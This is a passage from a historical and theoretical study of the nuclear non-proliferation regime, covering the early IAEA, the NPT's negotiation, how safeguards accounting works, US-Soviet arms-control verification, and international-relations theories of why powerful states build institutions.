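However, the exchange worked only if states could not get the same help on easier terms, and the Soviet Union offered such terms. It asked its customers to promise peaceful use and return used fuel, but it did not send inspectors.

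Critics also questioned the wisdom of promoting an industry that could produce bomb material. The British writer Leonard Beaton suggested in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain it. Fischer defends the policy by arguing that governments could slow the spread of the technology but not stop it, and that no other country showed any interest in leading an effort to control it. He is probably right that the technology would have spread in the long run, but that does not mean Washington had to speed it up, as it did by competing with Moscow to give away reactors.

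### Bypassing the agency

The fuel bank never really operated. At the end of the 1956 conference, the United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Only minute quantities reached Vienna, and the agency never needed a storehouse or guards. Nuclear power was developing more slowly than expected, and buyers found it simpler to deal directly with manufacturers. A few buyers later used the agency as an intermediary for political reasons. Mexico and Yugoslavia, for example, obtained American power reactors through it to avoid formally buying from a superpower.

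The United States did the most to make the agency unnecessary as a supplier. According to an American speech to the statute conference, posted by the advocacy group ICAAD, the United States already had direct agreements with 39 nations, and by the end of 1959 it had concluded them with 42. Many members of Congress preferred these agreements because they let Congress decide who received American material, and members did not want it to reach the Soviet Union or its allies. Officials could also argue, correctly, that the agency had no working safeguards system, but the direct agreements gave states less reason to help it build one.

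The worst blow to the IAEA was a US proposal to let Euratom, rather than the IAEA, inspect the reactors and fuel that Washington was negotiating to supply to Euratom. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded this nuclear community in 1957. The IAEA's first director general, Sterling Cole, was a former US congressman whom Washington had installed although Moscow wanted a scientist from a neutral country. In May 1958 he sent angry telegrams to Strauss and then to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the Board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

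Strauss sided with Cole at a meeting in June, where both argued that other regions might set up their own bodies to avoid outside inspection. The State Department and Eisenhower decided otherwise because they wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany to its neighbours, and because Euratom already had a safeguards system in use. The agreement, which took effect in February 1959, committed Euratom only to consulting the IAEA and aiming for "reasonably compatible" methods.

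The decision that kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978 also removed Moscow's best reason to support them. West Germany was the country the Soviet Union distrusted most, and the IAEA could now tell it nothing about West German reactors. Moscow sided with India and other critics of safeguards. The United States, the agency's sponsor, had spent years persuading Moscow to join, yet it made the decision for reasons that had almost nothing to do with nuclear inspection.

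Cold War quarrels took up much of the Board's time. It met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958, and held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. In June 1958 it voted 17 to 6 against a Soviet-backed Indian proposal to do without a safeguards division for the time being.

Canada and Japan broke the deadlock when Canada in effect donated three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor and both countries asked the agency to safeguard it. The Board approved special rules for that reactor in January 1959, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. The first general safeguards system followed on 31 January 1961, after two more years of argument. It covered reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, mainly research reactors, so it left out the large power plants that suppliers hoped to sell.

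The rules for inspectors, which the Board approved that June, gave them far less power than the statute did. A government could reject any inspector, and it normally had at least a week's notice of a visit. It could also choose the inspector's route and send its own officials along. Many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners examining their most advanced industry at all, and the exemption of the leading nuclear states made it harder to accept.

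By then the agency was doing useful work on safety and medical isotopes, but it had achieved little in any of the main roles Eisenhower had imagined for it. When the Board chose Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist with American support, to succeed Cole in 1961, the Soviet governor announced that he would neither speak to him nor answer his letters.

### Why Washington handed over its inspections

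Most of the American agreements with individual countries provided for the IAEA to take over safeguards eventually, but Washington had made that a distant prospect by giving the agency so little to do. Japan was the first to press for the transfer, proposing in September 1958 that the agency take over inspections under Japan's agreement with the United States. Washington agreed to this once the agency was "prepared to undertake this service".

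The 1961 system made it practical to keep the promise, and the United States, Canada and Japan began consultations that year. The United States also invited the agency to practise on three American research reactors and one power reactor. In February 1963 the Board agreed to extend the system to reactors of any size, including those in power plants. In June the Soviet Union, which had opposed safeguards for years, voted for the revised rules, giving the agency the support of both superpowers.

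Fear of proliferation had also grown. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. An inspector from a multinational agency was likely to reassure a country's neighbours more than an official from the government that had sold it the reactor.

The transfer required Washington to give up less control than the original plan for a fuel bank would have. Under that plan, the agency would have helped decide who received American uranium, and many in Congress disliked that. After the transfer, the United States still chose its customers and negotiated the terms of supply, and the agency only checked how those customers used what they bought.

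The United States therefore decided to require IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom. At first, every partner except Japan objected strongly, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA might send inspectors from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment and the partners still depended on American supplies, so they accepted the requirement.

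Japan signed first, on 23 September 1963, placing two large reactors and 11 smaller facilities under the agency's safeguards. By mid-1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors.

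## 1963 to 1991: Washington and Moscow as joint sponsors

In September 1962 the Soviet governor at the IAEA, Vassily Emelyanov, still opposed safeguards. He told the General Conference that the system was "a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement", citing a small Norwegian reactor where scientists who wanted to rearrange the fuel for an experiment had to wait for the Board to meet (IAEA, *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting*, 1962). Nine months later he voted to extend the system to large reactors and, according to Fischer, told a startled Board that Moscow had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

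Emelyanov was not consistent about this. In September 1963 he told the General Conference that the agency's main function was to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963). But his complaints were now about money and research contracts, including one on irradiating chrysanthemums. Egypt, which had earlier sided with Moscow against safeguards, argued at the same meeting that extending them would create a "fictitious feeling of security" and would not limit the great powers' own weapons. The conference endorsed the extension by 57 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

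### Why Moscow changed its mind

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French atomic official who had helped negotiate the IAEA Statute, credited Moscow's new cooperation with Washington mostly to the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had also just helped to arm China, which became its enemy. Khrushchev wrote that Soviet experts had trained China's bomb designers, and that a prototype bomb was already packed for shipment when Moscow cancelled it, though Fischer warns that he is not always a reliable witness. Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause of the cooperation was West Germany and its growing nuclear industry.

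The German explanation fits what Moscow did over the next five years, but it does not explain the timing of the change. The agency had no more access to West Germany in 1963 than in 1962, because Euratom still inspected its own members. The thaw and the quarrel with China explain the timing better. The change may also have begun before June, since in February nobody on the Board voted against the principle of covering large reactors.

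The system then grew quickly. The Board approved new, much clearer rules in 1965, and extended them to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. By mid-1970 it had approved agreements with 32 states, up from 11 six years earlier, and the safeguards budget had more than tripled since 1965. Moscow, whose governor had once refused to speak to Director General Sigvard Eklund, supported his reappointment four times. Eklund often left political disputes for the Americans and Soviets to settle between themselves, and people began to compare the agency to a superpower condominium.

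### Drafting a treaty with a rival

Ireland had proposed a non-proliferation treaty at the UN in 1959, and China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made a treaty more urgent. The main obstacle was an American plan for a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles. Washington hoped the fleet would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. Moscow saw it as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) describes the two superpowers as contending with their own allies as well as with each other.

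*The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), a secret Soviet record, shows how narrow the gap had become by September of that year. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, that the United States would never give nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear country. He considered this 99% of the problem and complained of "theological rhetoric" about words such as access and joint control. Gromyko replied that a ban on transfers to individual countries would still permit a transfer to an alliance they belonged to. When he asked whether plans for the fleet still existed, Rusk said he didn't know either. Rusk then said off the record that Washington had its own reasons for never letting West Germany use American nuclear weapons.

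The final text of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes an alliance. It does not mention weapons that the United States keeps under its own guard on an ally's soil. American officials assured the Germans that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, but they wanted to avoid flaunting this to the Soviets. The ambiguity made agreement possible but left a grievance. Since the Cold War, Russia has demanded that all nuclear weapons return to their owners' territory, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025).

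Inspection was the other difficulty. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts at the disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on safeguards left blank. Euratom's members thought their own inspectors were good enough, but Moscow distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. In November Washington proposed letting states make their agreements with the IAEA individually or jointly, which would allow Euratom to keep its inspectors under the supervision of the IAEA's.

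A Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, objected that the proposal gave American allies special treatment, and said the Politburo would have to decide. But he also thought the two powers had only a month or two before the non-nuclear states united against them. These exchanges are among the American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Moscow accepted the proposal in January 1968, and on the 18th the two countries presented a complete treaty. American officials concluded that the Soviets had at first been concerned about West Germany and had since come to worry about proliferation in general. This is only the American interpretation, but it is consistent with how readily Moscow gave way in the end.

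### The bargain and its critics

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear explosives and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

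The joint draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one, but the resulting article committed the superpowers to so little that the journalist Fred Kaplan finds it amazing that anyone took it seriously. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst noticed another weakness. A member could legally build everything it needed to make bomb material, then withdraw and quickly make a bomb.

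West Germany had the most influence over the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written it. Bonn wanted assurances about NATO's nuclear arrangements, protection for Euratom and a time limit on the treaty. Washington had wanted unlimited duration but accepted 25 years, after which the members would decide on an extension. Even with these concessions, the West German finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, opposed the treaty, and Bonn signed only in 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor. *A subtle call to greatness* credits American diplomacy with winning an indefinite extension in 1995, which the two superpowers together had been unable to get during the Cold War.

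India objected to the exchange itself. When a Canadian diplomat threatened a review of aid and nuclear cooperation, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said she had to keep the option of a bomb because China and Pakistan were India's neighbours. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, opposed an explosives programme but still wanted a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals and firmer security guarantees. He also argued that either all countries or none should be free to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. This was awkward for Washington, which was still considering using them to dig canals.

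India refused to sign, and Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil. Italian officials complained of second-class status. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and his atomic energy officials were confident they could build a weapon at very short notice. One industrial objection was that inspections would burden only the non-nuclear countries, so the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA.

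On 12 June 1968, 95 countries voted for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN General Assembly. It opened for signature on 1 July and took effect on 5 March 1970. A country's vote was a poor guide to whether it would join, since Israel voted in favour and never did. The leverage other states had over a country was a better guide. West Germany, Italy and Australia depended on American protection and eventually joined. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had no such protection and did not give in to Canada's threats.

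In the mid-1960s, American intelligence counted as many as 15 countries with reasons to want the bomb. By 2008 only five more countries had built one: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The National Security Archive quotes the Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard, who think the number would have been much higher without the treaty. It also cites Etel Solingen, a political scientist who gives more weight to whether a bomb helps a government survive at home. The low number is not enough to decide between these explanations, because American alliances also discouraged several of the countries most likely to build a bomb.

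### How comprehensive safeguards work

The IAEA's older safeguards covered only particular reactors or shipments. The NPT required the agency to follow all the nuclear material in a country, but the agency had no procedure for doing so. A committee open to every IAEA member began work on one in June 1970 and finished in eight months. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly pressed for broad access, but the industrial countries that would have to admit the inspectors resisted. Japan, for example, wanted the agency to check only that a government had an accounting system, not to check the system's findings. The superpowers secured the agency's right to make its own measurements, and the Euratom countries won a rule limiting routine visits to agreed "strategic points" in each plant.

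A country that accepts these safeguards sends the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles any. Inspectors then visit to check the report. At this stage they have, in effect, free access to the places where the country says the material is.

The next step is accounting, much as in a bank. The country divides its plants into "material balance areas" and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. It reports these changes to the agency. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator stops and measures everything on hand. The agency subtracts the amount found from the amount that should be there according to the books. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

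MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. An inspector who has counted the fuel rods in a container can seal it, and need not count them again if the seal is intact at the next visit. Cameras over a storage pond can show whether anyone has moved used fuel. If a seal is broken or the film has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again, though neither proves theft.

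During routine inspections, inspectors compare the plant's records with the country's reports, count items, and weigh and sample some of the material. They choose some containers at random so the operator cannot prepare only the ones they will open.

A gram of missing material is too little to make a bomb, so the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make one. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The agency's traditional time goals are based on how long it might take to turn each material into a weapon.

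| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the agency aims to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, if unused in a reactor |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 220 kg left. If the operator and the inspectors find only 210 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

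Gaps also appear when nobody has taken anything, because scales and chemical tests are imperfect and some plutonium sticks to pipes. If the normal error in this factory's balance is 2.5 kg (one standard deviation), chance alone would produce a shortfall of 10 kg or more about once in 30,000 balances, so the inspectors would have a strong reason to investigate one. In a factory ten times as large, with the same percentage error, the normal error would be 25 kg, and chance alone would produce a shortfall of 10 kg or more in about a third of balances.

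Measuring nuclear material precisely enough to detect a small loss was the main technical problem from the start. According to Fischer, ten inspectors practised at a reprocessing plant in New York State in 1967, and less than 0.3% of the material that passed through it was unaccounted for. That was a good result for the ten tons of used uranium fuel in the exercise. However, 0.3% of a ton of plutonium is 3 kg, and a large plant may handle several tons a year. More frequent stocktaking, cameras and seals help, but accounting alone cannot rule out a small loss from a large plant.

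If the country cannot explain a gap, the agency may ask for a special inspection with wider access. An unresolved case goes to the Board, which may order the country to act at once. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the veto applies. The Board does not have to prove that anyone has built a bomb.

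The largest industrial countries accepted these terms only after they had a special arrangement. Euratom's five non-nuclear members and Japan refused to ratify the treaty until they knew what inspections they would face. Euratom proposed to apply the safeguards itself while the IAEA made spot checks. After long negotiations, the two organisations agreed that both would inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days in each plant. Japan obtained almost the same deal. The agency's negotiators said the reasons for these arrangements were purely technical. Fischer calls this a "convenient fiction", since the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify, which they did in 1975 and 1976. The sponsors accepted somewhat weaker terms and gained the two countries whose absence would have hurt the treaty most.

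### Exporters organise outside the treaty

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had not violated the NPT, because it had never joined the treaty. It also argued that it had kept its promise to Canada to use the reactor for peaceful purposes.

Two gaps were now obvious. The older safeguards agreements forbade use for "any military purpose" but did not expressly ban peaceful explosions, so the IAEA closed that loophole in its new agreements from 1975. The second gap was that countries outside the treaty could still buy plants for making bomb material. France was planning to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany was about to sell Brazil eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

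In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They worked outside the NPT largely because France, one of the main sellers, had not signed it. Rules made under the treaty would not have bound France, so a buyer that the others had refused could have turned to the French. Meeting separately also let the exporters act without asking the buyers, who would have outvoted them in any larger meeting.

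The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. To buy the items they listed, a country had to protect nuclear material from theft, accept IAEA safeguards on the goods and promise not to make any nuclear explosive. Suppliers were also supposed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group did not require buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards until 1992.

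Unlike most sponsors, the exporters supplied no staff or budget. They contributed only their power to refuse a sale, and each had to give up some trade for the arrangement to work. American pressure influenced the disputed sales of the 1970s more than the guidelines did. South Korea cancelled its purchase, and France cancelled its sale to Pakistan, but only after handing over the blueprints. Vice President Walter Mondale went to Bonn to stop West Germany's sale to Brazil and failed because the contract was too valuable to the West Germans.

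Buyers had reason to complain, because the NPT promised its members access to peaceful technology and a group of sellers had now decided by themselves which technology was too dangerous to share. The sellers could answer that, as India's test had shown, a promise of peaceful use could not be relied on.

### Two equals checking each other

The superpowers used a different method for their own weapons. They had argued since the 1950s about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. According to ACDA (2025), a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Washington wanted a few on-site inspections a year because it could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow replied that each country's own instruments were enough, although after the Cuban missile crisis Khrushchev offered two or three inspections as a political concession. They could not agree on a number,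 so the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests and banned the others, which each side could detect from a distance.

By the early 1970s each side could use satellites to photograph the other's missile silos and count its submarines as they were being built, which made more ambitious agreements possible. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on offensive missiles and one on defences against them. Two more treaties followed, in 1987 and 1991.

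| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | Joint commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Satellites and other national means | Standing Consultative Commission |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: at first two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site; one site each after a 1974 protocol | The same | The same |
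| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange, short-notice inspections and permanent monitors at one factory in each country | Special Verification Commission |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, regular data exchange, twelve types of inspection and data from missile tests | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |

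The limits in the 1972 agreements depended largely on what satellites could see. They covered launchers, because silos are easy to photograph, but not the number of warheads on each missile, because cameras could not see inside the nose cone. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to observe. Moscow did not have to disclose its own numbers, since the negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet forces.

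The agreements allowed a large build-up. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads rose while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

The INF Treaty covered missiles on trucks, which could move between one satellite pass and the next. The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base. Inspectors visited the bases to check the lists, watched the destruction of the missiles, and could return at short notice for years afterwards. Americans also lived outside a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, because the factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

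Banning a whole class of missiles simplified inspection, because any such missile found anywhere would be a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had noted the same advantage in forbidding all national uranium mines. START I was harder to verify because each side kept thousands of weapons. Inspectors could look under a chosen missile's nose cone to confirm that it had no more warheads than its owner had declared. The two sides also exchanged radio measurements from their missile tests, which helped to show what a new missile could carry.

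Disputes went to the joint commissions, where officials from the two countries met in private. Neither side could outvote the other, and there was no judge. This worked well for misunderstandings. In the 1970s the Soviets complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans eventually changed them. It worked much less well when one side had broken the rules. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it was a violation.

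The idea of an independent agency was familiar in Washington. In June 1968 the Washington Center of Foreign Policy Research (1968) published a study with designs for an international arms control organisation, including a discussion of national intelligence in verification. But an agency would probably not have done better, because each superpower already had better satellites and more weapons experts than any agency could have obtained. An agency would also have given citizens of other countries a close look at missiles and warheads, which neither government wanted. Most importantly, it could not have punished either side. The real penalty for cheating was that the other side would stop complying and build more weapons, and each government could impose that penalty without an agency.

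The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed an international inspector because the superpowers were not going to inspect each other's allies directly, and most members had no satellites of their own to monitor compliance. Moscow would not trust American or Euratom inspectors in West Germany, and Washington would have been just as reluctant to rely on Soviet inspectors in Eastern Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency, with staff from many countries, was the only inspector both would accept. Their rivalry made the agency useful to them, provided that it mainly inspected other countries.

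### Who was bound, and who would miss it

The NPT chiefly restrained countries other than its two main sponsors, so some scholars describe it as collusion between nuclear powers. The sponsors kept their arsenals and gave up only the freedom to share them, which neither much wanted to do. The bilateral treaties limited the sponsors' own forces, so each new missile programme or change of government could give them a reason to reconsider those treaties.

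The NPT also had many members with something to lose, while a bilateral treaty had only its two parties to keep it going. By 1990 the NPT had about 140 members. For many of them, its main benefit was the assurance that a neighbour was not building a bomb, which did not depend entirely on relations between Washington and Moscow. Concern about neighbours could keep countries out, as when Pakistan refused to join without India, but it also gave existing members a reason to want the others to stay.

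The early 1980s offer modest evidence that US-Soviet cooperation on non-proliferation was more durable than arms control between the two countries. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put off a vote on SALT II, signed in 1979, and the treaty never came into force. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces as new American missiles arrived in Europe. But the two governments kept consulting regularly on non-proliferation, and in 1985 the Soviet Union opened some of its civilian reactors to IAEA inspectors.

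The NPT's survival is ambiguous evidence that having many members keeps a treaty alive, because the NPT also restricted its sponsors less than any limit on their own missiles, so they had less reason to abandon it. We cannot tell from the Cold War record whether the members' stake in the treaty or its light burden on the superpowers mattered more.

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia took over its place in the NPT without renegotiating the treaty. START I, signed five months earlier, had not yet taken effect, and Soviet long-range weapons were in four countries. Those countries and the United States had to sign a new protocol in May 1992, in which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. START I entered into force in December 1994.

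## 1973 to 2015: theories of why powerful states build institutions

Between 1946 and 1968 the United States unsuccessfully proposed an atomic authority, founded the IAEA, and drafted the NPT with its main rival. Political scientists have several theories of why powerful states build such institutions. Most of these theories began with trade and money, and most were meant to explain what happens to cooperation when the leading state weakens. Few deal directly with cases where a sponsor turns against an institution while still powerful.

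### One state pays for everyone

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the debate in 1973 with a book about the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was so severe because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) quotes him: "There has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer".

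His argument grew into hegemonic stability theory. Its main premise is that a stable world economy is a public good, meaning that nobody can stop a country from benefiting even if it didn't help pay. Every state would therefore rather let others pay, and there is no world government to tax them. But if one state is so much larger than the rest that its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, it will pay. Cooperation should therefore begin when there is such a state and break down when there isn't.

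Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, applied this reasoning to six periods and concluded that free trade needs a dominant state to create and sustain it. Robert Gilpin (1981) argued that dominant powers build institutions around their own interests, and that newly powerful states remake the rules to suit themselves. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which, roughly, the leader bears the burden for everyone, from a "coercive" strand, in which the leader makes the others bear it.

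In the benevolent version, the leading state will fund a regulatory body alone as long as it gains more than the body costs. Suppose the body costs 6 and the leader gains 8 from it. The leader can pay the whole bill and still be 2 better off, while a second state gains 4 and pays nothing. If the leader's gain falls to 5, either because its economy has shrunk relative to others or because its government cares less about the issue, it would lose 1 by continuing to pay alone, so it stops and the body closes.

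Yet the two states together gain 9 from the body, which costs 6. If the leader pays 3.5 and the second state 2.5, each is 1.5 better off than without the body. Both states benefit from any split in which the leader pays between 2 and 5 and the second state pays the rest.

The core of Snidal's objection is that hegemonic stability theory has to assume that states cannot act collectively, but a small group often can. Neither state in the example can leave the other to pay, because the body closes if either refuses. In a large group, the body can survive some refusals. If ten states each gained 0.9, the total would again be 9, but any seven of them could cover the cost, so each would hope to be among the three that paid nothing.

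Small groups can still fail, since each of the two states would like the other to pay more, and they may argue until the body runs out of money. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish when a leader declines, but they thought his argument for this was ill-founded and offered a different model in its place.

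The nuclear cases count against the simple theory, because a single dominant state was neither enough to create a nuclear regime nor necessary for one. In 1946 the American lead was as great as it would ever be, and Washington was ready to supply almost everything the atomic authority needed. The plan still failed because it required Soviet consent, which the United States could not secure. Two decades later the NPT succeeded with two sponsors.

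The IAEA looks like a better fit, but some of what it offered was not a public good. A supplier can withhold reactors and fuel from any buyer, and the United States mostly chose to supply its friends directly. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, examined this problem in trade. According to Stone, Slantchev and London, she argued that many forms of international cooperation look more like private goods than public ones. Safeguards are closer to a textbook public good. Israel never joined the NPT but benefits from inspections in neighbouring countries that did.

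Stone and colleagues consider hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited", but still think the distribution of power matters. In their model, states repeatedly contribute to a public good. The leader decides how much effort to demand, and the others decide whether to join. An institution is an investment that helps members notice cheating and respond to it sooner. They find that a large leader builds institutions with a small group of members that put in a lot of effort, whereas a smaller leader gathers a broad group that puts in less. Participation generally rises as the leader declines.

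The early nuclear record fits this. When Washington had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it asked states to hand over their mines and plants. By 1957, when the Soviet Union had bombs too, Washington asked IAEA members for little more than their dues. But the NPT came later, when the superpowers were closer to equal, and most countries joined it even though it required far more of its members than the IAEA Statute did.

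Bell (2023) applies a milder version of the hegemonic argument to the present. Bell predicts that as American leverage declines, the United States will be less able to make and uphold non-proliferation deals, and will have to offer more in return for the ones it gets. The nuclear order will also become less attractive to both allies and adversaries. This forecast of growing difficulty is easier to defend than Krasner's claim that cooperation needs a dominant state to continue at all.

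### Institutions that outlast their founders

Robert Keohane did much to popularise hegemonic stability theory and became its best-known critic. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he objects that the theory considers only the supply of institutions. He argues that it cannot explain why institutions change later than the distribution of power does, why some last longer than others in the same field, or why there were so many more of them in his own day than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain supposedly led the world.

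Keohane's alternative starts from governments' demand for institutions. Governments that want to cooperate have to find out what the others are doing, bargain over terms and judge whether promises are reliable. Doing this afresh for every agreement is hard, and a standing institution makes it easier. Keohane compares such institutions to long-term contracts between firms. Members bend the rules, renegotiate them and may leave, but they know roughly what to expect of one another. In 1984 he added that an institution is much easier to maintain than to create, so governments that still find it useful can be expected to keep it going after its founder has declined.

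In the earlier example, suppose a new body costs 6 but an existing one costs only 3 to keep running over the same period. A leader whose gain has fallen to 5 will pay alone to keep the existing body, though it would refuse to build a new one. If the leader leaves, the second state, which gains 4, can also pay alone.

But the second state may gain less once the leader has gone. If the body relied on the leader for intelligence or for pressure on cheats, the second state's gain might fall from 4 to 2, and it would not pay the 3. Keohane's argument is stronger for a sponsor that supplied mostly money than for one that supplied most of what made the body useful.

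By the late 1970s IAEA safeguards had become hard to replace because the NPT, American supply agreements and the exporters' guidelines all required them. A government that wanted a different inspector would have had to renegotiate all of these with dozens of other governments. This is an example of lock-in, the process by which an institution becomes so difficult to leave or replace that it outlasts the conditions in which it was created.

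Powerful states sometimes deliberately use institutions to lock in their advantage. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks why the United States accepted limits on its power after 1945, when it was more powerful than ever. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order needs the consent of weaker states, which fear both domination and abandonment. The winner therefore accepts institutions that restrain it. In exchange, the others commit to rules that favour the winner and may continue to favour it after its power declines.

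Ikenberry thinks this exchange is most likely when the winner is far more powerful than the other states, because it then has more to offer them and they have more to fear from it. He also expects institutions to hold better between democracies, which can make more binding commitments. He admits that the United States tried to lock other countries into institutions while leaving itself as free as possible.

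The American planners of 1946 reasoned in much the same way. They expected to lose their atomic monopoly, so they thought they should trade it for permanent control. Ikenberry himself raises a difficulty with this strategy, because a weaker state that expects the leader to decline may do better to wait for a better deal. The Soviet Union, for example, waited and tested its own bomb in 1949.

The NPT is a more successful case of lock-in, although it bound other countries far more tightly than its sponsors. It doesn't support Ikenberry's point about democracy, since one of those sponsors was the Soviet Union. West Germany evidently understood that the treaty would lock it in, because it insisted on a 25-year limit.

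### Ways around the rules

Keohane and Ikenberry both expect institutions to restrain their founders to some extent. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), expects the founders to keep a way to avoid that restraint. He assumes that a state with attractive alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey rules that hurt it when the stakes are high. The other members want that state to stay, so they tolerate informal procedures that give it what it wants in exceptional cases. The formal rules apply in ordinary times. In the concluding chapter, he writes that these rules generally protect weak states and that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful ones.

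The weaker members also take part voluntarily. If the leading state asks for exceptions too often, they stop seeing the organisation as legitimate, and it becomes less useful to the leading state too.

Stone tests this on the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crises on condition that they change their policies. Using the IMF's own records of those conditions, he looks for American influence where he expects it, in exceptions for important countries that urgently need money. He also examines five crises, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001. In his judgement, the IMF favoured the United States so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. By contrast, the UN Security Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, and the United States sidelined it.

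In the early IAEA, the United States installed its own choice of director general and exempted Euratom from the agency's inspections, which helped to turn the Soviet Union against safeguards. This mostly fits Stone's account, but much of the American advantage was formal, because the IAEA Statute and the NPT openly favoured the leading nuclear states. A powerful state needs fewer exceptions when everyone already accepts unequal rules.

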